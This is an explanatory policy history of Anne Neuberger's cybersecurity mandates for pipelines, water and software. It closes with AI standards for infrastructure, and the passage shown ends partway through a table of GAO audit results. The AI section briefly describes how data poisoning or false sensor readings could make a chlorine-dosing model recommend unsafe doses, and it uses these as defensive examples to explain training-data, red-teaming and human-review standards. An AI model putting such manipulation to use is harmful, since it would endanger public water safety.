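# Anne Neuberger on cybersecurity rules for critical infrastructure and their extension to AI

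## 2021 to 2024: required security standards for pipelines, railways and water

Anne Neuberger, an American cybersecurity specialist, was the White House's deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology from 2021 to January 2025. She came from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, where she was the first chief risk officer. At the White House, she pressed for minimum cybersecurity requirements for the companies and public bodies that run pipelines, railways, water systems and hospitals. These requirements are basic practices, such as patching software and checking systems for weaknesses, that a regulator can compel an operator to adopt.

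In US policy, critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger the public or the economy. The government divides them into 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leads on water, the Department of Energy leads on energy, and the Department of Homeland Security is the sole lead for eight sectors, from dams to information technology, as the law firm Freshfields set out in *New Federal Policy Creates Path Forward for Mandatory Requirements* (2024). A lead agency does not necessarily have legal power over the companies in its sector. That power belongs to the sector's regulator, if it has one.

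Private companies own and operate most of this infrastructure. A White House fact sheet of July 2021 called the federal cybersecurity laws that applied to them a patchwork, which Congress had adopted as threats to particular sectors drew attention. Banks, nuclear plants and the electricity grid had binding rules. Most other operators had only voluntary guidance, and bills in Congress over the previous decade had not changed that.

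### The Colonial Pipeline attack

In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. The company's 5,500 miles of pipeline, which supplied roughly 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, stood idle for days, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*, and drivers queued at petrol stations.

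Neuberger has several times described this episode as the point when the government's approach changed. She gave her fullest account in March 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in a discussion published as *The Biden-Harris Administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy*. She said researchers and intelligence analysts had long warned of such a disruption, but everyone had expected it to come from a hostile state in a crisis. Instead, a criminal group caused it with routine tools. When officials asked what security practices the operator had in place, they found that the government did not know.

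Her case for *minimum* requirements depends on that word "routine". If only an intelligence service could have shut down the pipeline, basic precautions would have been irrelevant. Kemba Walden, then acting national cyber director, drew a somewhat different lesson on the same stage. She stressed that so much had depended on a single vulnerability and a single engineer, and concluded that responsibility lay in the wrong place.

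### The pipeline directives

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), better known for screening airline passengers, was the first regulator to act. Congress had given it the power to order transport companies to deal with threats and, in an emergency, to issue those orders without the usual comment period. Its administrator, David Pekoske, explained how the agency had used that power when he spoke at a second CSIS event in mid-2023, published as *The Biden Administration's Cyber Plans for Critical Infrastructure*.

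After the attack, nobody knew how common ransomware was among pipeline companies, because no company had to report it. So TSA began by requiring reports. Its *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021), in force for one year from 28 May 2021, applied to operators that the agency had notified were critical. They had to report incidents, review their existing practices and name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour. All reports went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which passed the same text to every other agency with an interest. During the attack, Pekoske recalled, one agency after another had called Colonial's chief executive, often with the same question.

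A second directive followed in July 2021. It applied to fewer than 100 companies and, unlike the first, was prescriptive. Operators had to adopt specific protections against ransomware by set dates, write a contingency and recovery plan, and review their network design every year. Before the directives came out, Neuberger had offered the chief executives a top-secret briefing at the White House. Pekoske counted this among the most important steps because the executives then understood why their technical staff would be coming to them with requests.

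The briefing did not make them like the directive. Companies objected that TSA might be asking them to drop practices they thought good, that compliance would need heavy investment, and that it would probably change core business processes. TSA held a series of roundtables with them, and within a year it had replaced the list of measures with a performance-based rule, one that states the outcome and lets the company choose how to reach it. The rewritten directive had four outcomes:

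- Separate the office network from the operational technology, the systems that run valves and pumps. Pekoske blamed the disruption of May 2021 on poor separation, or on Colonial's not knowing how well separated its networks were.
- Control who can get into critical systems.
- Monitor those systems continuously, so as to detect intruders.
- Patch in order of priority, following CISA's ranking, across pipelines that may have thousands of valves.

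Each company then wrote an implementation plan for reaching these outcomes, and TSA approved it. A separate assessment programme checked whether the approved measures worked, and the results were used in the next version of the plan. Companies also needed an incident response plan, and in 2023 TSA was preparing to add exercises to rehearse it.

TSA extended the same framework to railways and then, in March 2023, to airports and airlines. In October 2022, Neuberger had put the numbers at 57 rail and 104 air entities, according to Nextgov's *4 Critical Infrastructure Sectors to Get New Cyber Rules*. The list was not based on size alone, because a short line that links a depot to the main freight network might matter more than a much longer one. The Defense Department helped identify such lines because it moves troops and equipment on the same tracks.

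At the mid-2023 event, Neuberger spoke of "a measurable improvement" in pipeline security, but neither she nor Pekoske gave a measurement, and both were describing their own work. The institutional changes are firmer evidence. Companies that had fought the July 2021 directive helped to write its successor, and the government could see for the first time how prepared an entire sector was for a known threat.

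### A chart of legal powers

TSA had unusually strong powers that other agencies lacked. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, Neuberger's staff reviewed existing laws sector by sector to see what each agency could already require, and recorded the results in what she called the master chart. She showed the chart, which had three columns, at the mid-2023 CSIS event.

| Legal position | What the government could do | Examples she gave |
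|---|---|---|
| Powers existed but agencies had largely not used them | Issue requirements directly | Pipelines, railways, aviation |
| Safety rules existed | Apply those rules to cybersecurity, with some rulemaking | Chlorine in drinking water |
| No power to compel | Rely on voluntary practice, or ask Congress | Emergency services |

The chlorine example explains the reasoning behind the middle row of the chart. Regulators already limit how much chlorine a water system may add. Digital systems now adjust the dose, so anyone who breaks into them can change it. She argued that a duty to keep the dose safe must therefore extend to the security of those systems. An agency can announce such a reading of an existing law or rule by issuing an interpretive rule, which is much faster than Congress passing a statute. The argument is hard to fault as engineering, but the chart could not settle whether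 the legislators who wrote the safety law had given the agency that power.

In July 2022, Neuberger said at another think tank, "We really need the Hill to put in place those mandatory standards", according to The Record's *Top White House cyber official says Congress should push for digital security mandates*. She compared the standards to seatbelts and airbags, which come with the car. On water, where an EPA rule was reportedly due soon, she wanted Congress to clarify the agency's authority. She said some agencies hesitated to act without Congress's backing.

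Congress did not pass an amendment by Representative Jim Langevin, a Democrat, that would have laid the groundwork for agencies to align their powers and set standards for the most important companies. Trade associations from across the sectors wrote to Senate leaders to oppose it. Representative John Katko, the senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, spoke at the same October 2022 event as Neuberger. He said his party had disagreed with the proposal and that any such law should wait until companies had some experience of the incident reporting act passed earlier that year.

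In March 2023 Neuberger told CSIS that "we have the vast majority of the authorities we need". This is compatible with her earlier statement, because she still named sectors without authority, including education and critical manufacturing, and still expected to go to Congress about them. But the emphasis had shifted from passing new laws to reinterpreting existing ones, after the legislative route had closed. The National Cybersecurity Strategy, published that month, also called for using existing powers and seeking new ones where those fell short.

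### The water rule

On 3 March 2023 EPA told the states that existing regulations already required them to examine cybersecurity in their sanitary surveys, the inspections that drinking water utilities undergo every three years. EPA (2023) said that voluntary measures had brought "minimal progress", that many systems had not adopted basic practices, and that attackers had already shut down treatment processes and locked control networks. In the same announcement, Neuberger defended the rule as flexible, saying it let water systems work out the most effective way to protect their services.

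In a January letter, before the rule appeared, national water associations called the survey approach ineffective and burdensome for utilities and states, according to *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023) by NACWA, the wastewater utilities' association. On 17 April, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit to set the rule aside, in a petition that the law firm Wiley summarised in *State Lawsuit Over New Cyber Rule Tees Up Legality of Federal Policy Changes* (2023).

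The states argued that EPA had imposed a new duty without first inviting public comment, and had called it an interpretation to avoid doing so. They said EPA cited no new statute because none existed, and that it was bypassing the scheme Congress had chosen for water cybersecurity in a 2018 law, America's Water Infrastructure Act. They also argued that the rule intruded on their sovereignty by changing how their inspectors worked.

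The states' objections about cost focused on small and rural water systems. In a statement quoted in ASDWA's *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023), Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that Washington was "hurting Iowa's small towns" and raising water bills at a time of high inflation.

The American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA) joined the case with more practical objections. AWWA and NRWA's *Court pauses Cybersecurity Rule for AWWA, NRWA water utility members* (2023) warned that states lacked the staff and procedures to carry out the rule, so utilities might face violations they had no way to prepare for. It also warned that sanitary surveys can become public, and that a published list of a utility's weaknesses would help an attacker. Both associations said they favoured stronger cybersecurity, but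 AWWA's chief executive said the survey was "not the right tool for the job".

EPA's announcement lends the small-system argument some support. It quoted the manager of a Wisconsin water commission, who was grateful for the agency's free help because he had no employees trained in network security. A utility like his would find a mandate hard to meet, but such utilities had also gone without protection under the voluntary approach. Free assistance is one way to address the problem while keeping the mandate.

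The court paused the rule on 12 July 2023 while it considered the case, and EPA withdrew it on 11 October. In *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, Radhika Fox, the head of EPA's water office, cited the litigation and encouraged states to review cybersecurity voluntarily, an approach EPA had dismissed seven months earlier. The court never ruled on whether EPA had read the law correctly.

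EPA's effort failed because it relied on a legal shortcut in the sector that was hardest to regulate, so it doesn't show that minimum requirements themselves are unworkable. TSA had an explicit statute and dealt directly with fewer than 100 pipeline operators, which it had picked for their importance. EPA was relying on a reinterpretation of existing law, and had to work through state inspectors to reach thousands of utilities, many of them tiny.

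Neuberger responded by pointing to the next attacks. Late in 2023, groups linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards struck American water utilities through a vulnerable make of industrial controller, and another attack hit a large hospital chain. That December, she told an advisory committee that the week's events showed the need for baseline requirements (Friedman 2023, *Neuberger sees recent water, healthcare system attacks as evidence of need*). In March 2024, she and EPA's deputy administrator met state and local officials. "We must lock our digital doors to meet the threat," she said there, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The attacks support her view of the danger, but the states' complaint was about who may impose a remedy and by what procedure.

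Without the rule, the White House fell back on persuasion and older law. It encouraged every state to draw up a plan for its water systems by late June 2024. In May 2024, EPA issued an enforcement alert under existing drinking water legislation, listing steps that began with basics such as regular assessments and changing default passwords.

### Overlapping rules and the 2024 memorandum

Companies objected throughout that, under a sector-by-sector approach, several regulators might each demand something slightly different. Robert Silvers, then an under secretary of homeland security, conceded the point at the mid-2023 CSIS event. He said a company hit by an attack faces many federal, state and foreign reporting duties in the same 48 hours when it is busiest. The administration's remedy was to harmonise the rules, so that companies would not face duplicate or conflicting demands from different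 regulators. A council of agencies was drafting common definitions and deadlines for incident reports. Neuberger also wanted requirements harmonised and no more burdensome than their purpose required.

The president's staff could invite the Federal Communications Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission to meetings but could not instruct them, because both are independent agencies. Silvers admitted that there was not complete unity.

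Companies also suspected that voluntary goals would become mandatory. Industry groups said this in October 2022 about the performance goals CISA was about to publish, according to Axios' *White House readies new cyber regulation rollouts*. The suspicion proved partly justified on 30 April 2024, when President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). It directed agencies to set "minimum requirements and effective accountability mechanisms" for critical infrastructure, with existing voluntary standards as the starting point. Wiley's *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation* (2024) described a significant shift towards regulation. It also noted that the memorandum encouraged states and localities to set their own requirements, which could add to the duplication that harmonisation was meant to remove.

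NSM-22 turned the approach behind Neuberger's chart into presidential policy, but it had the same weakness as the chart. A memorandum cannot create legal powers, so agencies still had to rely on the ones they had, as Freshfields observed. They also had to report on the gaps in those powers, with a proposal for legislation, by 25 January 2025, five days after Biden left office.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The ruling weakened the legal basis for rules that stretched old laws to cover cybersecurity, and Axios cited the water rule as an example. Mark Montgomery, who directs a successor to Congress's commission on cyber policy, told Axios that the system had been broken before the ruling and would now be harder to fix, because Congress is badly equipped to write regulatory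 detail itself.

### The rules in late 2026

The pipeline requirements have outlasted the administration that wrote them, but they are still directives that TSA has to keep renewing. TSA extended both series shortly before the change of president, as CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners* reported. A further version took effect on 3 May 2025, under President Trump, and kept the performance-based design, according to the security company Dragos's summary, *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). In early 2026 TSA was seeking approval to keep collecting companies' plans for another three years. It estimated that the paperwork would take 100 companies a total of 80,231 hours a year, or about 800 hours each.

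For hospitals, Neuberger had announced only nonbinding minimum guidelines from the Department of Health and Human Services in October 2022. Fourteen months later, after the attack on the hospital chain, she was still arguing for a baseline.

EPA's *Cybersecurity in Sanitary Surveys* still listed the 2023 water rule as withdrawn in March 2026. Federal policy has since leaned towards partnership. In September, the White House presented a joint project in Texas as a national model, according to *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint* (Geller, 2026). Two months earlier, the Department of Homeland Security had proposed a new framework for critical infrastructure security. The Trump administration had scrapped the previous framework in 2025, which experts and operators protested, according to *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*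 (Geller, 2026).

Congress did pass one broad mandate, the 2022 incident reporting act, but it remains unfinished. Operators in every sector would have to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24. CISA missed its statutory deadline for the detailed rule and then aimed for September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Poireault reported in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) that the rule was still pending on 28 September and key details were uncertain. Three days later, the consultant Patrick Miller wrote in Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) that a utility can still have to report a single incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and its own definition of a reportable incident.

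## March 2023 and after: making software makers responsible for insecure products

The pipeline directives and the water rule put duties on the organisations that run infrastructure. But much of their software comes from other companies, and a water utility cannot fix a flaw in code it cannot access. On 2 March 2023 the Biden administration proposed shifting part of the responsibility to software makers. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) called for a law on software liability, which would make these companies legally responsible for harm caused by their insecure products.

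The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office separate from Neuberger's, led the drafting of the strategy under its first director, Chris Inglis. At the launch at CSIS, his acting successor, Kemba Walden, called Neuberger and Steve Kelly, a member of Neuberger's staff, "apt partners" in the work. Because Neuberger did not write the strategy, which gives the administration's position, her own position has to come from what she said about it.

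### The proposal

The administration's case rested on incentives. Companies that sell vulnerable products rarely pay for the damage, and many ship them with insecure default settings or known flaws. Because they can disclaim all liability by contract, they have less reason to test before release. Buyers can't easily correct this by shopping around. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) notes that supporters of liability consider consumers ill-equipped to judge how secure a program is.

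Only Congress could change the law, and the administration wanted it to include four things:

- Liability for makers that fail to take reasonable precautions. The administration accepted that even the most advanced security programme cannot prevent every vulnerability, so a flaw alone would not make a company liable.
- A limit on contracts, so that makers with market power could no longer disclaim liability entirely.
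- A higher standard of care for software in "specific high-risk scenarios", which the administration did not list.
- A safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for companies that develop and maintain their products securely. It would draw on current best practice, such as the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and would change as practice improved.

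If a company built open-source code, which anyone may reuse, into a commercial product, the company would be liable, not the volunteers and others who wrote the code.

In *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift*, the law firm Pillsbury expected the combination to create de facto security standards that courts would enforce. A court would look at a software maker's precautions only after something had gone wrong, whereas TSA approves a pipeline company's plan in advance.

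### What Neuberger said about liability

On a press call the day before the launch, Neuberger endorsed the general aim of placing responsibility on those who can address the risks. At CSIS, an audience member asked specifically about liability and whether the White House had considered acting without Congress.

Walden answered first and more fully. She said the end user now bears the cost, and "that's just not effective". She wanted to shift it to the developers and assemblers of software that goes into critical technology, with a safe haven for those who build security in. Earlier in the event, she had also called the present arrangement unfair because her mother and children have to spot malicious links and school districts have to face international criminal groups largely alone. She expected the change to take years and to need Congress's help.

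Neuberger began by comparing software to cars. If an airbag is faulty, she said, people go after the car manufacturer. She had used the same comparison in 2022 when she asked Congress for mandatory standards, but she asked for nothing so definite on liability, where she said it had seemed "very premature to do more than call for it". She said the work had to be deliberate because the United States leads the world in innovation, and she listed questions for others to answer: what could be learned from other liability regimes, what "the lightest touch" was for software in critical uses, and where purchasing rules and other requirements already encouraged secure software, "so that additional regimes may not be needed".

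So she supported the principle but left open how far a law should reach. By her account, it might create no new liability in some areas.

### Purchasing power and visible ratings

She was more definite about two other ways to change the market. One was federal purchasing. In a May 2021 executive order, President Biden had set the principle that, in her words, "the U.S. government will only buy secure software for critical use". NIST wrote the standard. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, told agencies to collect attestations, which are signed statements that a supplier follows secure development practices. The White House approved a common form for these statements in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

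Neuberger reasoned that the government spends billions of dollars a year on technology and buys much the same software as everyone else, so a supplier that improves its product to keep a federal contract also improves it for hospitals and water utilities. The policy also carried the threat of lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue contractors that knowingly misrepresent their security practices. But such suits recover the government's money, so they would not compensate a utility for its losses from a breach.

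She also sought to make security visible to buyers. She told the CSIS audience that New York restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, which customers use to choose where to eat, and that a label could do the same for home routers. In July 2023 the administration unveiled the Cyber Trust Mark, a labeling scheme for connected devices. At the Billington Cybersecurity Summit that year, she said devices should carry the label by Thanksgiving 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reported. NIST was working on a standard for routers and the Department of Energy on one for smart meters, and Amazon and Best Buy had expressed strong support.

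At the same summit she raised the possibility of grading infrastructure operators from A to D. The restaurant comparison works less well here, because a household cannot switch to a water utility with a better grade. Pressure to improve would have to come from voters or a regulator. Neuberger said that when the government tells a company about a vulnerability, it makes a great difference if a regulator can ask for a plan to fix it and hold the company to that plan. Publishing a D might also help attackers choose a target, a risk similar to the one the water associations had warned about with published surveys.

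### A hypothetical breach at a water utility

An example shows what liability would add to these measures. Suppose a small town's water utility pays $40,000 for software that controls chemical dosing. An attacker exploits a coding error in the software and changes the settings. Nobody is hurt, but the utility spends $900,000 on investigators, manual operation and new equipment.

American commercial law lets a seller and a buyer agree to limit the buyer's remedy to a refund, repair or replacement. The Association of Corporate Counsel explains that this law covers goods, but that similar principles apply to software. If the utility signed such a contract, it recovers at most $40,000 and bears the remaining $860,000.

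Under the proposal, the supplier could not disclaim all liability if it had market power, though a small specialist firm might not have any. A court would ask whether the supplier had taken reasonable precautions. It might well expect more care than usual, because dosing drinking water would probably count as a high-risk use.

| Law that applies | What the supplier did | Who bears the $900,000 |
|---|---|---|
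| Ordinary contract terms | Makes little difference | The utility, less a refund of up to $40,000 |
| Proposed liability, no safe harbour | Skipped basic security testing | The supplier, less a share for any lapses by the utility |
| Proposed liability, no safe harbour | Followed a recognised standard but missed the error | Depends on whether a court finds the precautions reasonable |
| Proposed liability with a safe harbour | Skipped basic security testing | The supplier, less a share for any lapses by the utility |
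| Proposed liability with a safe harbour | Followed a recognised standard but missed the error | The utility, less any refund |

The safe harbour matters only when the supplier followed the standard. It spares that supplier the uncertainty of a trial but leaves the utility paying almost as much as it does today. Walden's aim of taking the cost off the end user would be met only where the maker had been careless. Any benefit to other users would have to come from software with fewer flaws.

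### Objections and replies

The security technologist Bruce Schneier had argued for software liability since at least 2003. Schneier (2023), in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy*, called the document "basically a smart strategy" but said the implementation details are always the hard parts. Liability raised the same difficulties as his example, cloud security, where someone has to decide what a requirement means technically, who pays and who checks.

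Legal scholars have discussed software liability since the 1980s without agreeing on a standard of care, the level of security a maker must reach to avoid blame, according to The Record's *The struggle for software liability*. Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford University, proposed one in January 2024. Makers would be liable for harm caused by any flaw on a list called the floor, which would cover well-understood flaws that no product should contain, such as a default password that the user cannot change. Makers that followed best practice in development would get a safe harbour, and courts would decide the cases in between.

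Steve Lipner, who created Microsoft's secure development process and now runs SAFECode, an industry nonprofit, criticized both parts of this scheme. In *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, Lipner (2024) agreed that the cost should move from user to vendor but thought lawsuits were the wrong way to do it. He argued that the list of easy flaws is short and that software without them could still be badly insecure, because the dangerous flaws are hard to find. Errors in how programs handle memory account for around 70% of reported vulnerabilities in major products, decades after engineers first described them. The best detection tools still miss some of these errors and raise false alarms.

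The safe harbour had a different problem, which was how detailed its legal standard should be. Dempsey thought NIST's framework was too general and pointed to a 168-page Microsoft guide as an example of the detail he wanted. Lipner, who knew the guide well, noted that part of it was a list of 32 errors that one programming tool from 2008 could detect, and that Microsoft had long since replaced the tool. He argued that a standard detailed enough for a court would fit only one company's products and would soon be out of date. He also predicted that plaintiffs would treat any flaw as proof that the maker had broken the standard, so even careful companies would spend money on lawyers rather than engineers.

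Schneier, in *On Software Liabilities*, agreed with Dempsey. He wrote that courts already divide blame for car accidents among drivers, manufacturers and road conditions, and that restaurants still bear some responsibility for food safety even though they can't eliminate every risk. These comparisons answer the complaint that perfect software is impossible, but they do less to answer Lipner's worry about the cost of defending weak claims. The law firm Alston & Bird (2023) also pointed out that attackers often exploit several products together, and that the strategy gave no meaningful guidance on how the products' makers would share the liability.

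In a debate published as the Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem* (2023), the law professor Paul Rosenzweig, who supported liability, called the safe harbour both essential and the hardest part to implement. He estimated that NIST's general cybersecurity framework was 18 to 36 months behind the best current thinking, but thought standards for software development might age more slowly.

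His opponent, Jamil Jaffer of George Mason University, said liability would crush innovation and entrench large companies, which can absorb the cost. Rosenzweig thought courts could expect less of a small business than of a large one, as they already do over data breaches. He thought a reasonable company would list the open-source components it used and do some checks on them. Jaffer then asked how a firm with three or four programmers was supposed to know whether Russian agents had tampered with an open-source library it used. Rosenzweig called that "a bit of a red herring" and changed the subject. In IT Pro's *US National Cyber Strategy allays fears over liability for open source vulnerabilities*, Amanda Brock, chief executive of the British open-source organisation OpenUK, welcomed the exemption for open-source developers. The exemption does not help the kind of small firm Jaffer described,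 because the duty to check passes to whoever sells the finished product.

Henry Young of the software trade group BSA told The Record that thinking about liability takes time from more valuable work. Liability could also discourage makers from disclosing flaws, since plaintiffs could use a published flaw as evidence. The administration promised to encourage coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and makers agree when to publish a flaw, but the outline of the safe harbour contained no specific protection for companies that report their own flaws.

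Others objected that the proposal punished the wrong party. In *Should Software Companies Be Held Liable for Security Flaws?*, Daniel Castro (2023) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the attacker "the obvious culprit" and software companies a scapegoat. He also doubted that a lack of money explains insecure software, and argued that companies would pass the cost of liability to customers with no guarantee of better security. Schneier had addressed the point about attackers in 2003, writing that the attacker, the maker and the network's owner all share the blame, but the owner bears the whole cost. Most attackers are beyond the reach of a lawsuit, so blaming them does not settle how the maker and the owner should divide the cost.

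Rosenzweig and Jaffer disagreed most sharply over whether makers are careless. Rosenzweig read out the dates of the top ten vulnerabilities on a government list of those that attackers routinely exploit, and none was newer than 2020. Jaffer answered that the makers had fixed them, but operators had not installed the fixes for fear of disrupting critical systems. If Jaffer was right, liability for makers would do little about those ten, and a patching requirement like TSA's would do more. The two policies address different failures, either of which could harm the utility in the example.

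Industry representatives also told The Record that customers can already negotiate security terms with their vendors. But few customers have the leverage or knowledge to make demands, according to experts The Record interviewed, and a small-town utility surely has neither.

### What became of the measures

The Biden administration never produced a liability bill, and Congress has passed no such law. ONCD brought law professors together on 27 March 2024 to discuss standards of care, safe harbours and limits on disclaimers, and Neuberger gave one of the opening speeches, according to the White House's *ONCD Aims to Incentivize Secure Coding Practices to Protect All Software Users* (2024). Later that year an ONCD official, Nick Leiserson, told The Record that the scholars favoured lawsuits but that officials were considering "a more regulatory approach", at least for setting the standard of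 care. He expected the consultations to last until the end of March 2025, by which time Biden had left office. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said progress was slow partly because the White House deferred to industry.

When Neuberger left in January 2025, she named software liability, China and AI as the three "tentpoles" of her office's work, according to Axios' *Biden cyber legacy defined by AI, China and software security*. Axios reported that officials had known liability would take nearly a decade. Neuberger could report that 100% of pipelines, 70% of railways and 60% of airports met the baseline requirements for their sectors, but she had no comparable results to report on software liability. She advised her successors to "use the power of procurement".

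A month later, in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, Dempsey (2025) conceded that one would normally assume Biden's proposal was dead. He tried to interest the Trump administration in smaller steps, starting with industrial control systems, the kind of software in the water example.

The purchasing policy was easy to undo because it had needed no new law. In her last week in office, Neuberger had overseen a second executive order on cybersecurity, which included a plan to write the attestations into the federal purchasing rules. The Trump administration withdrew that plan, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts. On 23 January 2026, OMB cancelled the attestation requirement itself in a four-paragraph memorandum. Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides what assurance to ask for, and Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation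 Requirements* (2026) predicted that this would create more uncertainty for suppliers.

OMB's director, Russell Vought, said the old policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and had ignored insecure hardware, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). "Unproven" was fair, since nobody had shown that attestations made software safer, but SAFECode, whose members had to sign them, did not find them "especially burdensome". Lipner said in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode's main concern had been that the form covered too few of NIST's practices.

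The device label missed its Thanksgiving target and launched in January 2025 at the CES electronics show in Las Vegas. The Federal Communications Commission, which runs the scheme, later investigated the Chinese ties of UL Solutions, the scheme's lead administrator. UL Solutions gave up the role in December 2025.

The European Union has gone further than Washington. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, and does not require proof that the maker was careless. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury, damage to their property or loss of personal data, so a water utility could not use it to recover its $900,000.

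## 2023 to January 2025: applying the same approach to AI used in infrastructure

The last audience question at the launch of the cybersecurity strategy on 2 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, was about emerging technology. Neuberger answered that much of the trouble in cyberspace came from having to secure digital infrastructure whose builders had not expected economies to depend on it. With AI, according to the CSIS transcript, officials were starting to ask "what trust and safety confidence do we need" before anyone deployed models in different ways. She wanted that question answered in advance, whereas with pipelines the government had asked about security practices only after an attack.

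Neuberger, speaking about cloud computing, said security should be "baked in". She did not call this "secure by design", the principle that the maker builds security into a product from the start. Walden used a similar phrase, "security by design", at the same event. CISA ran the federal campaign named Secure by Design.

Neuberger's first extended remarks on AI had little to do with infrastructure. In a mid-2023 CyberScoop interview, *Deputy National Security Advisor Anne Neuberger on addressing the security threats*, she said AI presented "very new and major risks", many of them poorly understood. She named malware, more precise deepfakes, tailored phishing messages and biological weapons. These risks all come from people misusing a model rather than from a model running part of a water plant. Her remedies relied on cooperation with the AI companies. The White House was discussing voluntary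 controls with them, and she thought they knew the systems best and could do the red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would). The White House had also given them classified cybersecurity briefings, as it had done for pipeline executives two years earlier.

### The infrastructure provisions of the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Neuberger had helped to draft it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Rules Can Draw on Approach to Cyber, White House Adviser Says* (2024). Its text, in the Federal Register (2023), set out a sequence for critical infrastructure:

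- Within 90 days, and every year after that, the agencies responsible for each sector had to assess how AI might expose it to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks.
- Within 180 days, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to work NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks into safety guidelines for operators.
- Within 240 days of those guidelines, the national security advisor, who was Neuberger's superior, and the director of OMB had to coordinate agencies' steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof".

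The last step took the AI order beyond gathering information and made it resemble the pipeline programme. TSA had moved from requiring reports to requiring protections in about two months, whereas the AI order allowed about 14. The order also gave agencies no new legal powers, so each would have had to find its own authority for a mandate, and the president could only encourage independent regulators to do the same.

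Discussions of AI and infrastructure often run three problems together:

- **Securing AI used in infrastructure.** A utility lets a model adjust a pump or a chemical dose, and the model fails or an attacker manipulates it.
- **Using AI to defend infrastructure.** Engineers use a model to find flaws in software and fix them. A separate part of the order told the Defense Department and DHS to run pilot projects of this kind on government systems.
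- **Stopping attackers who use AI.** Criminals use a model to write malware, and their target may have no AI at all. Most of what Neuberger told CyberScoop concerned this problem.

These problems need different remedies. Testing a utility's model won't stop AI-written malware from reaching its billing system, but patching and network separation might. CISA's template for the agencies' assessments covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design. It therefore combined the third problem with the first. Other parts of the order dealt with AI for defence.

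### A model that sets the chlorine dose

In an interview with WIRED in February 2024, Neuberger called the sector assessments the most overlooked part of the order. In the procedure she described, each regulator determines which AI risks its existing safety rules already cover, then adds protections against the rest to its sector's minimum cybersecurity requirements. Her 2021 chart of legal powers followed the same reasoning, starting with the rules agencies already had.

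Neuberger gave the example of a model that sets chlorine levels in drinking water after heavy rain. A regulator might set standards for the model's training data, red-teaming, and a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve its decisions.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate where each standard would apply. Heavy rain washes soil and plant matter into rivers and reservoirs. This material uses up chlorine, so the treatment plant has to add more to leave enough to kill germs. Suppose it normally adds 2 milligrams per litre, and after a storm the model recommends 6. If the material uses up 4.5, then 1.5 remains and the water is safe. If it uses up only 1, then 5 remains, which is above the federal limit of 4.

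The existing safety rule covers part of this risk by limiting the chlorine in the water, whether a person, a simple controller or an AI model sets the dose. But regulators apply the limit to a yearly average, so an afternoon of excess chlorine would not necessarily violate it, and the rule does not address how the model determines the dose. The three standards would fill that gap.

A standard for training data might require records from severe storms, because a model trained only on mild ones cannot be relied on in a severe one. It might also require the utility or its supplier to check that nobody has altered the records. An attacker who altered them, which is called data poisoning, might cause the model to call for too much chlorine.

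Testers would red-team the model before it went into service. They might feed it false sensor readings that show clean water as dirty, and see whether it calls for 6 milligrams anyway. They could repeat the test with a broken sensor, since a fault can mislead a model as badly as an attack.

The human in the loop would be an operator who approves any unusual dose. But a dose of 6 milligrams can be right or wrong, and the operator can't tell which from the number alone. The standard would only work if the operator also had an independent measurement of the chlorine left in the water, and enough time and training to act on it. Without these, the operator could begin approving doses out of habit.

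The last step of the procedure was the weak one because EPA had withdrawn its cybersecurity rule for water four months before the interview. Water, the sector she chose, therefore had no federal minimum of the kind she wanted, and no rule to which a regulator could add these standards. TSA, by contrast, could have added equivalent standards for pipelines to its directives.

Her procedure also put the duties on the operator, although a small utility would probably buy its model and might never see the training data. For ordinary software, she had supported moving some responsibility to the maker. She does not appear to have said whether AI developers should be liable for harm their models cause.

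### What the agencies found and what they asked for

The nine lead agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, compared them with six basic steps of risk assessment. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported these results:

| Step | Assessments that completed it |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
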